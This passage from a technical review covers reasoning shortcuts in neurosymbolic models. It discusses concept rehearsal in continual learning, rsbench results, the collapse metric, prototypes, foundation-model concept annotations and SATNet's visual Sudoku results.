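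MNAdd-Shortcut has the same four sums of even digits as MNIST-EvenOdd, so an extractor can again read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get these sums right. The trained models often learned this shortcut, probably because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and if 4 is read as 9, the sums then determine the other four values.

In CLE4EVR, a model can learn red and gray correctly in the first task and then use the same two values for green and blue in the second. Red and green objects never appear together, so the model can treat them as the same color and still predict the labels correctly. In the end, it may need only two values for all ten colors.

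### Concept rehearsal

The study's own method, COOL (short for "concept-level continual learning"), combines a few concept annotations with concept rehearsal. For each stored example, it keeps the concept probabilities that the earlier model predicted. While training on a new task, it adds the following penalty, averaged over a batch of stored examples:

α × KL(new concepts ‖ stored concepts) − β × ln p(y | x).

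The first term penalizes the model for changing how it interprets an old example, and the second for getting that example's label wrong. The weights α and β set the balance between them.

Marconato and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the average loss over the t tasks seen so far:

average loss ≤ (1/t) × loss on the new task + ((t − 1)/t) × [old model's loss on earlier tasks + γ × change in concepts].

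The change in concepts is the total difference between the old and new concept probabilities on all examples from earlier tasks. The constant γ is finite if both models give every correct label a probability above zero, but it can be large if some of these probabilities are very small. If the old model did well on the earlier tasks and the new model assigns nearly the same concept probabilities to their examples, the new model also does well on them. The bound holds for wrong concepts too, so rehearsal can preserve a shortcut just as well as correct concepts, and COOL therefore also needs annotations whenever shortcuts are possible.

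### Results on old and new combinations

On MNAdd-Seq, DeepProbLog needed no concept annotations. After the ninth task, it got 6.9% of the sums from all tasks right without replay, 68.3% with DER and 71.9% with COOL. The gap between DER and COOL is small, given DER's standard deviation of 9.4 points. COOL had a clearer advantage on tasks it had not yet trained on, where it beat an untrained network by 83.2 points and DER did so by 44.5.

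The rules themselves also reduced forgetting. A concept bottleneck model, which learns how to compute the label from the concepts, got only 38.0% of the sums right with COOL. It recognized 78.1% of the digits, with the help of annotations for 10% of the examples, but it forgot how to add. This can't happen to DeepProbLog, because it is given the rules.

The next table shows DeepProbLog's results on the two sequences with shortcuts, as means and standard deviations in percent. The last column gives its accuracy on combinations absent from all the tasks, such as an even digit next to an odd one.

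| Sequence and method | Annotated examples | Labels | Concepts | Labels on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut, DER | none | 41.4 ± 13.1 | 19.6 ± 17.4 | 7.9 ± 1.7 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, COOL | none | 38.8 ± 26.3 | 24.1 ± 18.1 | 4.9 ± 2.0 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, DER | 1% | 76.2 ± 1.9 | 49.3 ± 0.1 | 7.3 ± 0.4 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, COOL | 1% | 67.9 ± 2.0 | 77.7 ± 1.9 | 53.2 ± 3.9 |
| CLE4EVR, DER | none | 77.7 ± 1.4 | 7.7 ± 2.8 | 27.5 ± 2.7 |
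| CLE4EVR, COOL | none | 70.7 ± 5.7 | 8.5 ± 4.5 | 25.6 ± 2.3 |
| CLE4EVR, DER | 1% | 73.3 ± 3.0 | 19.1 ± 1.9 | 24.9 ± 3.4 |
| CLE4EVR, COOL | 1% | 83.2 ± 0.5 | 85.9 ± 2.9 | 91.1 ± 1.5 |

Without annotations, COOL was no better than DER, as expected from its design. With 1% of the examples annotated (about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects), it did far better on concepts and new combinations. Raising this to 10% improved the results only slightly.

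DER received the same annotations but didn't retain what it learned from them. Its concept accuracy on the digits was 49%, as we'd expect if it read odd digits correctly and even digits wrongly. The second task contains only odd digits, and the model can still get the stored sums from the first task right if it starts reading even digits as odd ones. On CLE4EVR, a concept accuracy of 19% suggests that DER kept the correct concepts for only one of the five tasks.

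The scores on new combinations fit this explanation. With the shortcut described above, every sum of an even and an odd digit is off by 5. Among the new pairs of even digits, only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 come out right. If training included the four even sums in both orders and all new pairs are equally common, the accuracy would be 6%, close to DER's 7.3%. In CLE4EVR, the objects in the new combinations never match in color or shape. A model that divides the ten colors evenly between two values, and does the same with the shapes, would correctly classify both color and shape as different about a quarter of the time, close to the scores of 25.6% and 27.5% without annotations.

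On MNAdd-Shortcut, DER had a higher label accuracy than COOL, 76.2% compared with 67.9%. Someone who looked only at the labels on familiar tasks would have chosen DER, which fails on almost every new combination. Time and memory aren't reasons to prefer DER either, since on MNAdd-Seq the two methods took practically the same time per pass through the data and needed almost the same amount of memory.

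### Explanations and formal verification

Wrong concepts also make explanations misleading, even if the task never changes. A car that stops for a person but gives a red light as the reason is one example. The collapse on BDD-OIA would have a similar effect, because a model that maps all the scenes behind an action to one combination of concepts gives the same reasons every time it chooses that action. A passenger might notice the mistake by comparing the explanation with the view through the windshield. An engineer who has only the log of predicted concepts and actions would find nothing wrong, because the concepts are always consistent with the actions.

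Formal verification has a related weakness. It aims to prove that a model has a given property for all inputs, for example that the car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so neurosymbolic verification uses a learned concept instead. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that if the "pedestrian" concept is badly learned, the verification is untrustworthy.

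The proof would establish that the car stops whenever the extractor reports a pedestrian. DeepProbLog satisfies this for any extractor, because its inference layer enforces the rule. That includes an extractor that never reports pedestrians, in which case the proof doesn't guarantee that the car stops for real people. If engineers use swapped concepts to verify a separate driving network, they may prove that it stops at red lights and believe they have proved that it stops for pedestrians.

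### Whether it matters if only the action counts

Someone who only wants the car to act correctly could object that these problems are irrelevant, because a shortcut gets the training labels right by definition. On BDD-OIA, the two models with the lowest concept scores had the highest action scores, and adding concept annotations, which cost money, made DeepProbLog slightly worse at choosing actions.

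The objection is correct for the swap of pedestrians and red lights, as long as the rule stays the same. The swap preserves the decision for all eight combinations, so it does no harm even if some of them become more common.

Other shortcuts depend on gaps in the training data and can cause wrong actions under the same rule. Suppose pedestrians appear in the training frames only when the light is also red. An extractor that never detects pedestrians would then get every training label right, but the car would keep going when someone stepped onto the road at a green light. Test frames from the same source would have the same gap, so this extractor would get the same action score as one with the harmless swap.

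A model can also comply with the rules and still drive unsafely. The rule against outputting "stop" and "move forward" together concerns only the actions, so DeepProbLog always satisfies it, even when its concepts are wrong. The rule about stopping for pedestrians connects an action to a concept, so it protects people only if the extractor detects them.

The evidence for harm in practice is still indirect. The 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA found poor concepts on real driving scenes but didn't reuse those concepts under a new rule. The continual-learning study found failures on new tasks and combinations, but only with digits and computer-generated objects.

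The objection also weakens the case for using a neurosymbolic model. An ordinary network can predict actions directly from the frames, without the work of writing rules and defining concepts. The main benefits of that work are reuse, explanation and guarantees about pedestrians, all of which require correct concepts.

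## Scenes of coloured shapes: concept labels, prototypes and pretrained models

On the driving scenes, concept annotations helped more than any other remedy, but real traffic is too complicated to work out how many annotations a model needs. For scenes of coloured shapes, we can calculate it. Researchers have also used such scenes to test a cheaper source of the same information, a handful of labelled examples per concept. Another possible source is a pretrained model that already connects words such as "red" and "square" with images. (Counts without a named source are again direct calculations.)

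### A rule about shapes and colours

Kand-Logic is the Kandinsky task with three images of three objects each. Each object is a red, yellow or blue square, circle or triangle. The colours in an image form one of three patterns (all the same, all different, or exactly two the same), and so do the shapes. The label is 1 if all three images share a colour pattern, a shape pattern or both. For example, if each image has exactly two objects of the same colour, the label is 1 whatever the shapes are.

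The label depends only on whether colours and shapes are the same or different, so an extractor can exchange red and blue without changing a label. It can even exchange colours with shapes. Suppose it swaps red with square, blue with circle and yellow with triangle. It classifies a red circle as a blue square and a red triangle as a yellow square. Three red objects with different shapes become three squares with different colours, and the label stays the same because the rule treats colour and shape alike.

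If one network reads each object separately, it can rearrange the colours in six ways, rearrange the shapes in six ways, and either keep colour and shape as they are or swap them. Of these 72 remappings, 71 are shortcuts. If training includes every possible scene, there are no other shortcuts, because merging two values would give some scenes the wrong label. For example, suppose a scene has one image of three red squares and two images that each contain two red squares and a blue circle. The correct label is 0, but a network that reads blue as red finds a single colour in every image and returns 1.

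A joint extractor, which processes all nine objects at once, can classify every scene labelled 1 as nine red squares and every scene labelled 0 as one fixed arrangement that breaks the pattern. It then predicts every label correctly using only two of the 387,420,489 possible combinations.

Gaps in the training data make merging possible for a shared extractor too, as they did in the continual-learning version of CLE4EVR. In the rsbench version, the label is 1 if at least two objects in a scene have the same colour and shape. Any rearrangement of the ten colours preserves this rule, even when the data are complete. Bortolotti and colleagues overlook such relabelling when they write that once all colours and shapes occur, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another.

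### Label and concept scores on rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues compared five models on three of the eight rsbench tasks: MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA. SDD-OIA replaces the real frames of BDD-OIA with computer-generated traffic scenes, so that researchers can control which combinations of concepts occur.

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks received the rules and the labels. A concept bottleneck model with a linear top layer received the labels and some concept annotations: 100 examples for the digits, 20 for the shapes and about 700 for the traffic scenes. The other two models, an ordinary network and one built on image features from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, predict labels directly. The table gives mean F1 scores over ten runs, in percent, and the collapse for Kand-Logic.

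| Model | EvenOdd: labels | EvenOdd: concepts | Kand-Logic: labels | Kand-Logic: concepts | Kand-Logic: collapse | SDD-OIA: labels | SDD-OIA: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 87 | 25 | 69 | 80 | 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 77 | 35 | 0 | 82 | 46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89 | 44 | 36 | 59 | 0 | 60 | 61 |
| Ordinary network | 57 | 7 | 72 | 33 | 17 | 93 | 44 |
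| Network on CLIP features | 62 | 4 | 99 | 32 | 0 | 90 | 43 |

On Kand-Logic, the model with the highest label score has a concept score of 32%, about the same as guessing among three colours or three shapes. The concept bottleneck model has the highest concept score but the lowest label score, probably because a linear layer can't express the rule.

The concept scores in the last two rows are less reliable than the others. These networks have no concept outputs, so Bortolotti and colleagues used TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to find each concept in the network's internal values, then checks whether moving those values toward the concept would raise the network's output. If a network represents a concept in a way that a linear classifier misses, TCAV underestimates its concept quality. The researchers are also inconsistent about how TCAV affects collapse. In the main text, they attribute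 low collapse values partly to noise from TCAV, but in the appendix they warn that TCAV can make collapse look too high.

An additional experiment used exclusive-or of four bits, with a separate network for each bit. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels and 51% of the bits right. Eight remappings of the bits preserve the label, and six of them invert exactly two bits. Since the standard deviation was only six points over five runs, most of the models had probably learned one of these six and got two of the four bits right. Bortolotti and colleagues instead take concept accuracies near 50% as a sign that the models favour neither the correct reading nor the shortcut.

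rsbench also turns the ambulance example into an experiment. After training on the ordinary traffic rules of SDD-OIA, the models faced scenes under the emergency rule. The label score fell from 80% to 62% for DeepProbLog and from 82% to 72% for Logic Tensor Networks. This is more direct evidence of harm than the experiments on BDD-OIA gave, although the scenes are artificial and ordinary misreadings may explain part of the drop. The network on CLIP features lost only nine points, but that tells us little about its concepts. It predicts actions directly, so there is no inference layer in which to change the rule.

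Later work, such as the diffusion experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, has confirmed that training on labels alone yields poor concepts. The label scores on Kand-Logic have been harder to reproduce. In the 2024 BEARS experiments, DeepProbLog learned the labels only when given ten annotated red squares. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss on Kand-Logic without annotations. All three got only 50% of the labels right, so strictly speaking they hadn't learned a shortcut.

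### Why collapse misses a swap

To calculate collapse, Bortolotti and colleagues count the concept combinations that a model predicts at least once on the test set (p) and the combinations that occur among either the true or the predicted ones (m). Then

collapse = 1 − p/m.

Exchanging colours with shapes leaves p equal to m, so the collapse measure does not detect the exchange, just as it does not detect the swap of even and odd digits. Logic Tensor Networks can therefore have a collapse of 0 on Kand-Logic with a concept score of 35%.

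The measure can also be too high. Suppose a test set contains five combinations, and a model misclassifies each as a different combination that never occurs in the data. No combinations have merged, but p is 5 and m is 10, so the collapse is 50%. Because a single prediction is enough for a combination to count as used, a few stray errors can also hide a real collapse. A confusion matrix shows both swaps and merges, but like the concept score, it requires concept annotations for the test set.

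### How many concept labels are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues call concept supervision the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts, but it takes a lot of annotation. The training set of Kand-Logic has 4,000 scenes with 18 concepts each, so annotating every concept takes 72,000 judgements, compared with 4,000 for the scene labels.

For a joint extractor, even that isn't enough to cover every possible scene. About 202 million combinations have label 1 and 185 million have label 0. As in digit addition, annotating one combination doesn't restrict how a joint extractor reads any other, so in the worst case someone would have to annotate all 387 million. The 4,000 training scenes contain at most 0.001% of them.

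If one network classifies every object separately, there are only nine kinds of object, and three annotations can rule out all 71 shortcuts. As with the digits, it matters which objects are annotated. Annotating a red square and a blue circle leaves one shortcut, which swaps red with square, blue with circle and yellow with triangle, because it still classifies both objects correctly. Annotating a red circle as well rules it out.

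The number of annotations drops from 387 million to three entirely because the extractor is assumed to read each object separately and to treat all red squares alike. A network that memorizes individual images might not treat them alike. BEARS helps choose which objects to annotate, whereas prototypes change how the network uses the annotations.

### Classifying by distance to a few examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia replace the usual concept extractor with prototypical networks, a method from research on learning from few examples. A network turns each image into a vector, called its embedding. For each concept, the method averages the embeddings of the labelled examples, and this average (the centroid) serves as the concept's prototype. If z is the embedding of a new image x and m_c the centroid of concept c, then

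p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_k‖²), summed over every concept k that competes with c.

For example, if the squared distances to the centroids of red, yellow and blue are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The inference layer then uses these like any other concept probabilities. Training teaches the model to classify further labelled examples by their distance to the centroids and to predict the correct labels for the remaining data.

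This should make shortcuts harder to learn because the labelled and unlabelled images pass through the same network. To classify every unlabelled 4 as a 9, the network would have to place those images close to the labelled 9 and far from the labelled 4, which they resemble.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also derive how the label loss L moves an embedding. With y_c for the current probability of concept c, the gradient is

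2 Σ (∂L/∂y_c) × y_c × (m_c − Σ y_k m_k).

The inner sum is the average of all centroids, weighted by their probabilities. Because of the factor y_c, a concept whose centroid is far away has little influence on the update, even if it would satisfy the rules. The paper presents this as the difference from standard networks. However, a softmax layer, the usual last layer of a digit classifier, has a gradient of the same form, with freely trained weights in place of the centroids. Prototypes differ in that labelled images determine the centroids.

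### The clustering assumption and its guarantee

The theoretical guarantee adds a third assumption to the two behind the counting formula. All images of a concept must lie closest to the same centroid, and images of different concepts must lie closest to different centroids. A centroid may still have the wrong label, so the model can swap concepts but can't merge them.

Under these assumptions, Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that one labelled example per concept leaves as many deterministic optima as annotating every occurrence of that concept. The example names the cluster, and the name then applies to every image in it. (The printed formula requires a concept to equal all the labelled values at once, which is impossible with more than one. They evidently mean that each labelled value must be read correctly wherever it occurs.)

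The result follows mostly from the assumption. If every concept forms its own cluster and has a labelled example, the labelled examples are enough to fix all the concepts without any rules. He and Li's analysis started from a similar grouping of images. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such clusters.

One of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own tests suggests that it often doesn't. They left some concepts without labelled examples and placed the centroids for those concepts at random near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, leaving one concept unlabelled lowered DeepProbLog's concept score from 94% to 65%, and leaving two unlabelled lowered it to 42%. This happened even though two labelled colours should be enough to identify the third, since only one cluster is left, and the same is true of the shapes.

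### Results with prototypes

For the main experiments on digits and shapes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per concept class. On BDD-OIA, they annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts. They compared models that use prototypes with the same neurosymbolic models trained without annotations, and with models pretrained on the labelled images. For digits and shapes, the pretrained models also received more than 150 altered copies of these images, such as shifted or rescaled ones. The table gives concept F1 scores and label accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

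| Task and model | No annotations: concepts | No annotations: labels | Pretraining: concepts | Pretraining: labels | Prototypes: concepts | Prototypes: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 4 | 87 | 55 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 4 | 99 | 42 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 61 | 39 | 89 | 95 | 91 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 25 | 50 | 91 | 81 | 94 | 99 |
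| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 20 | 50 | 90 | 77 | 92 | 88 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 50 | 90 | 76 | 90 | 79 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 8 | 77 | 5 | 71 | 16 | 63 |

The improvement is clearest on MNIST-EvenOdd, where prototypes reached at least 95% with all three models. The best earlier combination, entropy maximization with annotations for every 4 and 9, matched this for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks but reached only 31% with Semantic Loss. It also needed 3,360 labelled images, assuming the 16 digit pairs are equally common in the training set, whereas the prototypes used ten.

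Part of the gain may come from other changes, because the prototype models used a different network from the baselines. Repeating the pretraining before every pass through the data also brought Semantic Loss to 94%, though this was much less reliable with the other two models. With prototypes, the label accuracy of Semantic Loss barely changed, but its label F1 score fell from 99% to 74%. The drop is probably an artefact of how F1 is averaged. The data contain only three different sums, so if a model ever predicts a fourth, its F1 score is averaged over four classes, one of which scores zero.

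On Kand-Logic, pretraining on the labelled objects gave almost the same concept scores as prototypes, but prototypes gave better label accuracy, especially for DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog's 99% label accuracy is surprisingly high for a concept accuracy of 94%. If errors were independent, all 18 concepts would be right in only a third of the scenes. Many of the remaining errors must therefore leave the answer unchanged, as happens when the model attributes one object's properties to another in the same image.

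For both pretraining and prototypes on this task, an object detector first cut out each shape, and separate networks then classified shape and colour. These steps give the extractor much of the structure that reduces the number of annotations needed.

The result on BDD-OIA is weak. Prototypes lowered collapse from 82% to 35% and doubled the concept score, but only to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Label accuracy fell by 14 points. Concept accuracy was 60%, whereas predicting every concept as absent would give about 88%, based on the paper's counts.

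Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a problem with the driving annotations. Pedestrians are crossing the road in two frames, but the annotators marked them only in the frame where they were the reason for stopping. The other frame lacks the "person" label because the reason there was a red light. A few examples can't define a concept well if its annotation depends on the cause of an action as well as on what is visible.

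### Meaning from pretrained models

Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text. In this data, the word "red" goes with red things and "square" with square things, so a model that swapped the two would fit the text badly. The Kand-Logic labels lack this information. A pretrained model can be useful without being very accurate, as Yang and colleagues showed with a weak digit classifier.

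In the position paper *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein and Naik (2025) go further and question whether specialized training is still needed. They argue that the traditional approach generalizes poorly because of problems with compute, data and programs, and propose prompting a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) and passing its answers to a symbolic program. If the foundation model isn't trained on the task's labels, training can't push it towards wrong concepts that happen to fit them. The model can still misread a scene, but such errors will often produce wrong answers, which are easier to notice. Fine-tuning it on the labels would bring the original problem back.

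One such system is *Vision-Language Programs*, introduced in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), in which a vision-language model describes the images and a program does the reasoning. In one test, the task is to find the concept that distinguishes two sets of images. When prompted directly, the model Qwen3-VL proposed a complicated rule and missed a simple contrast involving round shapes. Separating perception from reasoning can therefore help even when the pretrained model recognizes the relevant properties.

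*Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a vision-language model to extract simple visual concepts from training images. It cites work from 2023 that found such models good at recognizing attributes but weaker at recognizing relations between them. This weakness matters less in Kand-Logic, where a program can compare the colours and shapes, than in driving, where concepts such as "obstacle on the left" describe where things are in relation to the car.

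The rsbench results for CLIP don't settle whether pretraining supplies the right meanings. Bortolotti and colleagues used only CLIP's image features and trained a new network on the labels. They didn't use the part of CLIP that connects images with words, so the new network had no information about which feature corresponds to the word "red".

### Noisy concept labels

A more common approach is to let a vision-language model annotate the training data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examined this for concept bottleneck models. Some methods score each image by its similarity to a text description of the concept. Others ask a model whether the concept is present, and may also have it mark where it appears. A network then learns to predict these annotations, and a linear layer learns to compute the label from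 them.

Debole and colleagues tested three such methods on three data sets. The automatic annotations could differ considerably from those of experts, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models often predicted labels correctly from poor concepts, and label performance was not strongly correlated with concept quality. This agrees with the rsbench results, although these models learned how to compute the label instead of following fixed rules.

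They also measured problems that accuracy can miss, including leakage, where the model's output for a concept carries extra information about the label. For instance, an output called "young" might also encode the name of a basketball team on a person's shirt. To detect leakage, they start with the concepts least related to the label and check whether the model's outputs for them predict the label better than the true concepts do.

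Another measure, disentanglement, is highest when each output depends on only one true concept. Like collapse, it doesn't detect swapped concept names. If the output called "red" responds only to squares and the one called "square" responds only to red objects, both outputs get a perfect score. Checking whether the names are right still requires concept accuracy.

For a neurosymbolic model, the kind of error in the annotations may matter more than their number. On Kand-Logic with all scenes in training, the rules can help correct an annotator that confuses blue with red, because it contradicts some labels, but not one that consistently swaps the two colours, because it contradicts none. Random errors are less harmful than consistent ones, because the correct reading still agrees best with the annotations overall.

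A small number of expert annotations can correct some of these errors. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines such annotations with a vision-language model's embeddings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes similar predictions for nearby points, extends the annotations to other images. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of models guided only by a vision-language model, even with 1% of the data annotated, and their probabilities were better calibrated. Like prototypes, the method relies on similar images lying close together, but a pretrained model supplies the distances from the start.

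### Shortcuts inside large models

In the 2025 paper, Debole and colleagues point out that vision-language models can hallucinate and rely on shortcuts learned in pretraining, and that a network trained on these models' annotations may inherit the same faults. CLIP's similarity scores, for example, can indicate a match where there is none. CLIP dates from 2021, so newer models may well annotate simple colours and shapes more reliably, but that would have to be measured for each set of concepts.

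An overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a closer parallel, called symbol hallucination. When researchers asked language models to produce both the concepts and a program for solving a task, the models produced concepts with little connection to the input and still reached high accuracy. So a plausible name such as "has a red object" is no better evidence of a concept's meaning than the symbol names in a hand-written logic program.

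Researchers have also studied theoretically when the internal representations of models, including foundation models, are guaranteed to correspond to the true concepts. According to the overview, they don't yet know how these guarantees relate to shortcuts when the conditions for the guarantees fail. Until they do, anyone using a pretrained model as a concept extractor has to check its concepts against annotated examples, as with an extractor trained from scratch.

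## Sudoku and other tasks with learned rules

In the tasks so far, people wrote the rules and training adjusted only the extractor. Some models also learn the rules from examples, which gives them a second place to go wrong. The problem came to light early in work on visual Sudoku. (As before, calculations without a named source are direct ones.)

### SATNet's first result

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each row, column and 3-by-3 block must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. In visual Sudoku, the filled cells are MNIST images, and the model has to find the digits for the empty cells.

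In *SATNet* (2019), Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti and colleagues built a network layer that learns such rules from solved puzzles. The layer represents a grid with 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of cell and digit. Its learnable weights act as a list of logical conditions, and it searches for values of the unknown variables that satisfy as many of them as possible. It solves a smooth approximation of this problem, so gradients can flow back both to the conditions and to a digit-reading network placed in front of the layer.

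After training on 9,000 puzzles given as symbols, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. With images instead of symbols, it solved 63.2%. Po-Wei Wang and colleagues took about 75% as the best possible score with images, because the puzzles had 36.2 filled cells on average and a network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly would read every filled cell correctly in about 75% of puzzles. They presented the image result as learning the rules directly from pictures.

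### The leaked digit labels

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found that the training had also supplied the connection between the digit symbols and their images. Symbol grounding is the problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for, such as the symbol 4 to images of a 4.

The loss compared all 729 variables with the solved grid, including those for cells that were already filled. In symbolic puzzles this made no difference, because the layer copied the filled cells unchanged. In visual puzzles, the copied values came from the digit network, so the loss compared the network's prediction for each image with the correct digit, which is ordinary supervised digit classification.

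When Chang and colleagues removed the filled cells from the loss, SATNet still solved 97.6% of symbolic puzzles but none of the visual ones. The digit network never did better than chance. Even with the leak from the filled cells, eight of ten runs failed. In the two successful runs, the network learned to read digits before the SATNet layer started to solve puzzles.

SATNet scored 0%, so it hadn't learned a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense. If the rules were known, the labels would determine the digits. An extractor that swapped 4 and 7 in the filled cells would put 4s and 7s in the wrong empty cells, so its answers wouldn't match the labels. But SATNet had to learn the rules and the digits at the same time, and it failed to learn either.

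Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test. A network turns one digit image into one of ten symbols, and a SATNet layer turns the symbol into the label. Any one-to-one assignment of symbols to digits works, because the layer can learn to translate it, so there are 10! equally good solutions. When both parts used a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs still failed. Accuracy reached 99.1% only after they changed the optimizer and the output function of the digit network.

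### Clustering first, naming later

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system without labels for the filled cells. They first sorted the digit images into nine groups with InfoGAN, a network that groups images by shape as it learns to generate them. A smaller network then learned to assign images to these groups. At this stage, the model could distinguish a 4 from a 7 but could not yet match each group to its digit.

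To find the names, they trained the SATNet layer with a loss that accepts any consistent renaming. For each group i, the loss looks for the digit j whose cells in the solved grid best match the cells where the layer predicts i:

loss = 1 − average over i of [ max over j of exp(−BCE(labels for j, predictions for i)) ].

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a logarithmic measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. The loss is zero exactly when the predictions equal the labels after a renaming. In practice, they replaced the maximum with a smoother function. The layer got only 22.3% of cells right in this phase, but that was enough to identify the renaming. They then held the renaming fixed and trained the whole model in the usual way.

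The repaired system classified 98.9% of the digits correctly and solved 64.8% of the visual puzzles, compared with 66.5% for SATNet with leaked labels. The repair failed when the images were clustered with less than about 88% accuracy, which happened in four of ten InfoGAN runs. Topan and colleagues also traced SATNet's unreliable runs to two implementation problems, one of them a bug in the gradient calculation, so the approach itself didn't cause the eight failures with leaked labels.

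Others have since learned the rules without the leak. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) reports that, on visual Sudoku without labels for the given digits, its learned constraints converged to the true ones. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues treat the digits in the filled cells as unobserved variables. Their method learns constraints between pairs of cells and uses an exact solver to solve the puzzles at test time.

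### When the label is only whether a grid is valid

In some versions of visual Sudoku, the model sees a full grid and must decide only whether it follows the rules. The digits are then interchangeable, because the rules only require them to differ. A shared extractor can permute the nine digits in 9! = 362,880 ways without changing any grid's label, and all but one of these are shortcuts. It can't merge two digits, since valid grids would then appear to break the rules.

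In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, two methods given no labelled example images classified more than 74% of grids correctly but fewer than 32% of the digits.

Revealing a few digits may not prevent reasoning shortcuts. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) covers a 4-by-4 Sudoku with known rules, in which photographs of airplanes, cars, birds and cats replace the digits. When every training grid also revealed the class of the top-left cell, all eight runs learned the right classes. When only 20% of the grids revealed it, six of eight runs learned wrong classes, and at 2%, seven of eight did.

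The networks in these failed runs satisfied every rule and classified every revealed cell correctly. On the other grids, their labels matched one wrong permutation of the classes in at least 99.7% of cells, so they must have memorized the images in the revealed grids, as a network could memorize a single labelled 0 in exclusive-or.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Concept bottleneck models learn both the concepts and the layer that computes the label from them. That layer is usually simple, so people can see which concepts led to an answer. Without concept annotations, the concepts have no names, and the layer can adapt to whatever the network produces.

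Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, define what such a model should learn. Let g be the true concepts, α the concept remapping, β the learned rule and β* the correct one. The model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(g) and β(c) = β*(ψ⁻¹(c)),

where ψ may change the order of the concepts and rename the values of each one, but may not merge values or mix concepts. The learned rule undoes the renaming and then applies the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair of remapping and rule that reaches the highest possible likelihood.

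For example, suppose the task is to label the sum of two digits as "odd" or "even", and an extractor reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 2. It reads a 4 and a 5 as (0, 2), for which the correct rule would give "even", the wrong label. But a learned layer can store "odd" for (0, 2) and (2, 0), and "even" for (0, 0) and (2, 2). These incorrect rules compensate for the misread digits, so the model labels all 100 pairs correctly. It uses only four of the 100 entries in its table of answers, so the other 96 can contain anything.

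If the extractor used 0 and 1 instead, the four entries would agree with ordinary addition. Reducing each digit to its parity in this way is also a shortcut when the rule is given.

A gap in the training data makes the outcome worse. Bortolotti and colleagues leave out all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second from the first. This gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of equal parity, so the model predicts every training label correctly. For the omitted pairs, it gives −1, which isn't a valid label.

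### Counting the joint shortcuts

To find the number of joint shortcuts, we count the pairs of a deterministic remapping and a deterministic rule that get every training label right, then subtract those with the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the counts for the parity task with an extended version of countrss. The table gives directly calculated values, which agree closely with their estimates. All pairs of digits occur in training, and the extractor reads the digits separately but may return them in either order.

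| Number of digits | Shortcuts, rule given | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
| 5 | 359 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1,480 |
| 8 | 262,143 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 million |

The very large numbers in the third column come mostly from entries that the model never uses. With four digits, an extractor that outputs only two values uses four of the layer's 16 entries, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill in the rest. These variants behave identically, so the last column counts them as one, which narrows the gap to about two to one for four digits and 17 to one for eight.

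Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended semantics, meaning that its concepts and rules are correct up to renaming. This extends the theorem for tasks with given rules and makes the same assumptions, except that extremality now applies to the learned layer.

Digit addition meets the condition if a shared extractor is trained on all 100 pairs. Two 3s and two 4s have different sums, so the extractor can't merge 3 and 4, whatever the layer learns. It can only rename the ten digits, and the labels then determine all 100 entries of the table. The same argument works for any M-unambiguous rule when every combination occurs in training. Parity isn't M-unambiguous, since two 4s and two 6s both have an even sum. In the parity task, every joint shortcut merges at least two digits.

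### What the models learned

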